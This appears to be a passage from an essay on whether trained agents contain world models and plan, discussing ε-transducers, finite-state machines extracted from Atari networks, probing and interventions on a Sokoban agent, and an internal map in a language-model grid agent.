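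However, these agents learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. Although the recovery method used only their choices, the experiment couldn't show whether an agent built without a world model would develop one. For the most experienced agents, lengthening the goals beyond about 100 tries hardly reduced the error, probably because the remaining error was in the agents' own models.

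*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues against assuming a single failure rate for all goals, since general agents don't perform equally well at everything. It gives guarantees for one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition's probability. If a robot were skilled at using one button in one room, its behaviour would reveal what that button does there, even if it failed at everything else.

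### What the recovered model is a model of

The observer's method needs only the agent's policy and the meaning of each instruction. If the instructions count as inputs, the policy is part of the ε-transducer, so anyone with the ε-transducer could recover the same probabilities. Anyone with a table of the agent's choice for every instruction could also recover them. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish a planner from Block's kind of machine. *General agents contain world models* states that the result proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

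The theorem makes planning more plausible when combined with a limit on the agent's size. A table of responses to every instruction would quickly become enormous as the goals got longer. In the test environment, at most 500 probabilities determine the best response to every instruction, because there are 100 state-action pairs with no more than five possible outcomes each. A small, competent agent would probably store something like those probabilities and a procedure for using them. The same kind of reasoning rules out a table of conversations, and the theorem strengthens it by showing what the compressed information must include.

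The method recovers how the environment really works, not what the agent believes about it. If we instead assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the method recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. But this assumes that the agent has a model. In both versions the observer supplies the goal, so the result can't show what the agent would pursue without an instruction.

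### State machines from game-playing networks

Researchers can examine a system's internal activity to learn whether it plans. Early work on game-playing networks looked for their internal states. In 2018 Anurag Koul and colleagues studied recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers from one step to the next. They inserted components that forced these numbers and the network's observations into a small set of discrete values. They could then write the network as a finite-state machine and minimise its number of states. They tested the method on six Atari games, and in Pong three memory states and ten distinct observations were enough for perfect play.

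Such a machine is close to an ε-transducer for the situations that arise in play, so an observer who knew the network's complete behaviour could have found it without examining the internals. Access to the internals only made the search practical. By convention, the action in these machines depends on the state alone, so a policy that uses three actions needs at least three states even if it remembers nothing. A three-state machine for Pong could therefore be reactive, and nothing in it would show that winning is the network's goal.

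Mohamad Danesh and colleagues argued in 2021 that minimising such a machine can hide how it works by merging states that have different meanings. In studies of seven Atari games and three control tasks, they instead started from the full machine and simplified it in ways that kept the policy's main decision points. The ε-transducer cannot show any distinction that disappears when states are merged exactly.

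### A plan inside a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied DRC, an agent that learned to play the game. DRC is model-free, meaning its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure.

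Bush and colleagues began with probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a feature from a network's internal activity. They looked for concepts useful in planning and then examined how plans form in the agent's activity. A successful probe doesn't show that the agent uses what the probe detects. *General agents contain world models* makes the related point that when researchers train a probe on labelled examples, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or in the two together.

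Bush and colleagues intervened on the plans they had found and confirmed that this changed the agent's behaviour. The plans also appeared in training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before acting. The agent's method strongly resembles a search that works forwards and backwards at once, with many steps in parallel. The researchers describe their results as the first mechanistic evidence that model-free agents can learn to plan.

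An observer could have found part of this in the ε-transducer. If the inputs include idle steps in which the puzzle stays the same, the complete behaviour shows whether the agent plays better after more of them. The observer can also predict the agent's later moves by combining the ε-transducer with the rules of Sokoban and running the game forward. Finding a plan inside the agent therefore does not improve the predictions of someone who already knows the complete behaviour, though it could help someone who has only a short record.

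The interventions, by contrast, overwrite the network's internal activity, which isn't one of its inputs, so an ε-transducer can't predict their effects. Such experiments can distinguish a planner from a lookup table even if the two always play alike. Changing one row of a table changes the response in that row, while changing a plan can redirect a whole series of later moves, as long as the agent keeps following it. On this evidence, the Sokoban agent does more than look up its moves. An observer limited to inputs and outputs could have suspected this but not shown it.

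### A map inside a language-model agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of a language model agent that has to reach a goal square on a two-dimensional grid, and also examined what happens inside the model. They compared its moves with optimal policies while varying grid size, obstacle density and goal structure. The agent's performance depended on the task's difficulty, but it held up when they altered the task without making it harder and when there were several goals.

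All of this is in the agent's input-output behaviour if the description of the grid counts as an input. Arghal and colleagues also found that the model's internal activity, which isn't part of that behaviour, encodes a coarse map of the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The agent's actions are broadly consistent with this map. When the model reasons before acting, the encoded information shifts from the layout of the grid towards the next move. Arghal and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests alone aren't enough to characterise how agents represent and pursue their objectives.

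A map of this kind could help explain ambiguous behaviour. Suppose the agent walks to the square next to the goal and stops. It may want to be on that square, or it may want to reach the goal and be wrong about the goal's location. If the internal map places the goal on the square where the agent stopped, the second explanation becomes more likely. But a coarse map may not distinguish adjacent squares, and if the agent's actions are only broadly consistent with the map, other factors may also influence them.

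Internal evidence also needs interpretation. A probe would find no overall picture of the world in Flint's program, so a failed search doesn't prove that a system has no model. Even a number that clearly represents an outcome doesn't by itself show whether the planner seeks or avoids that outcome. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite pairs, a planner that stores −1 for an outcome may still seek it by looking for the lowest total, so an observer also has to follow how the planner uses the number.
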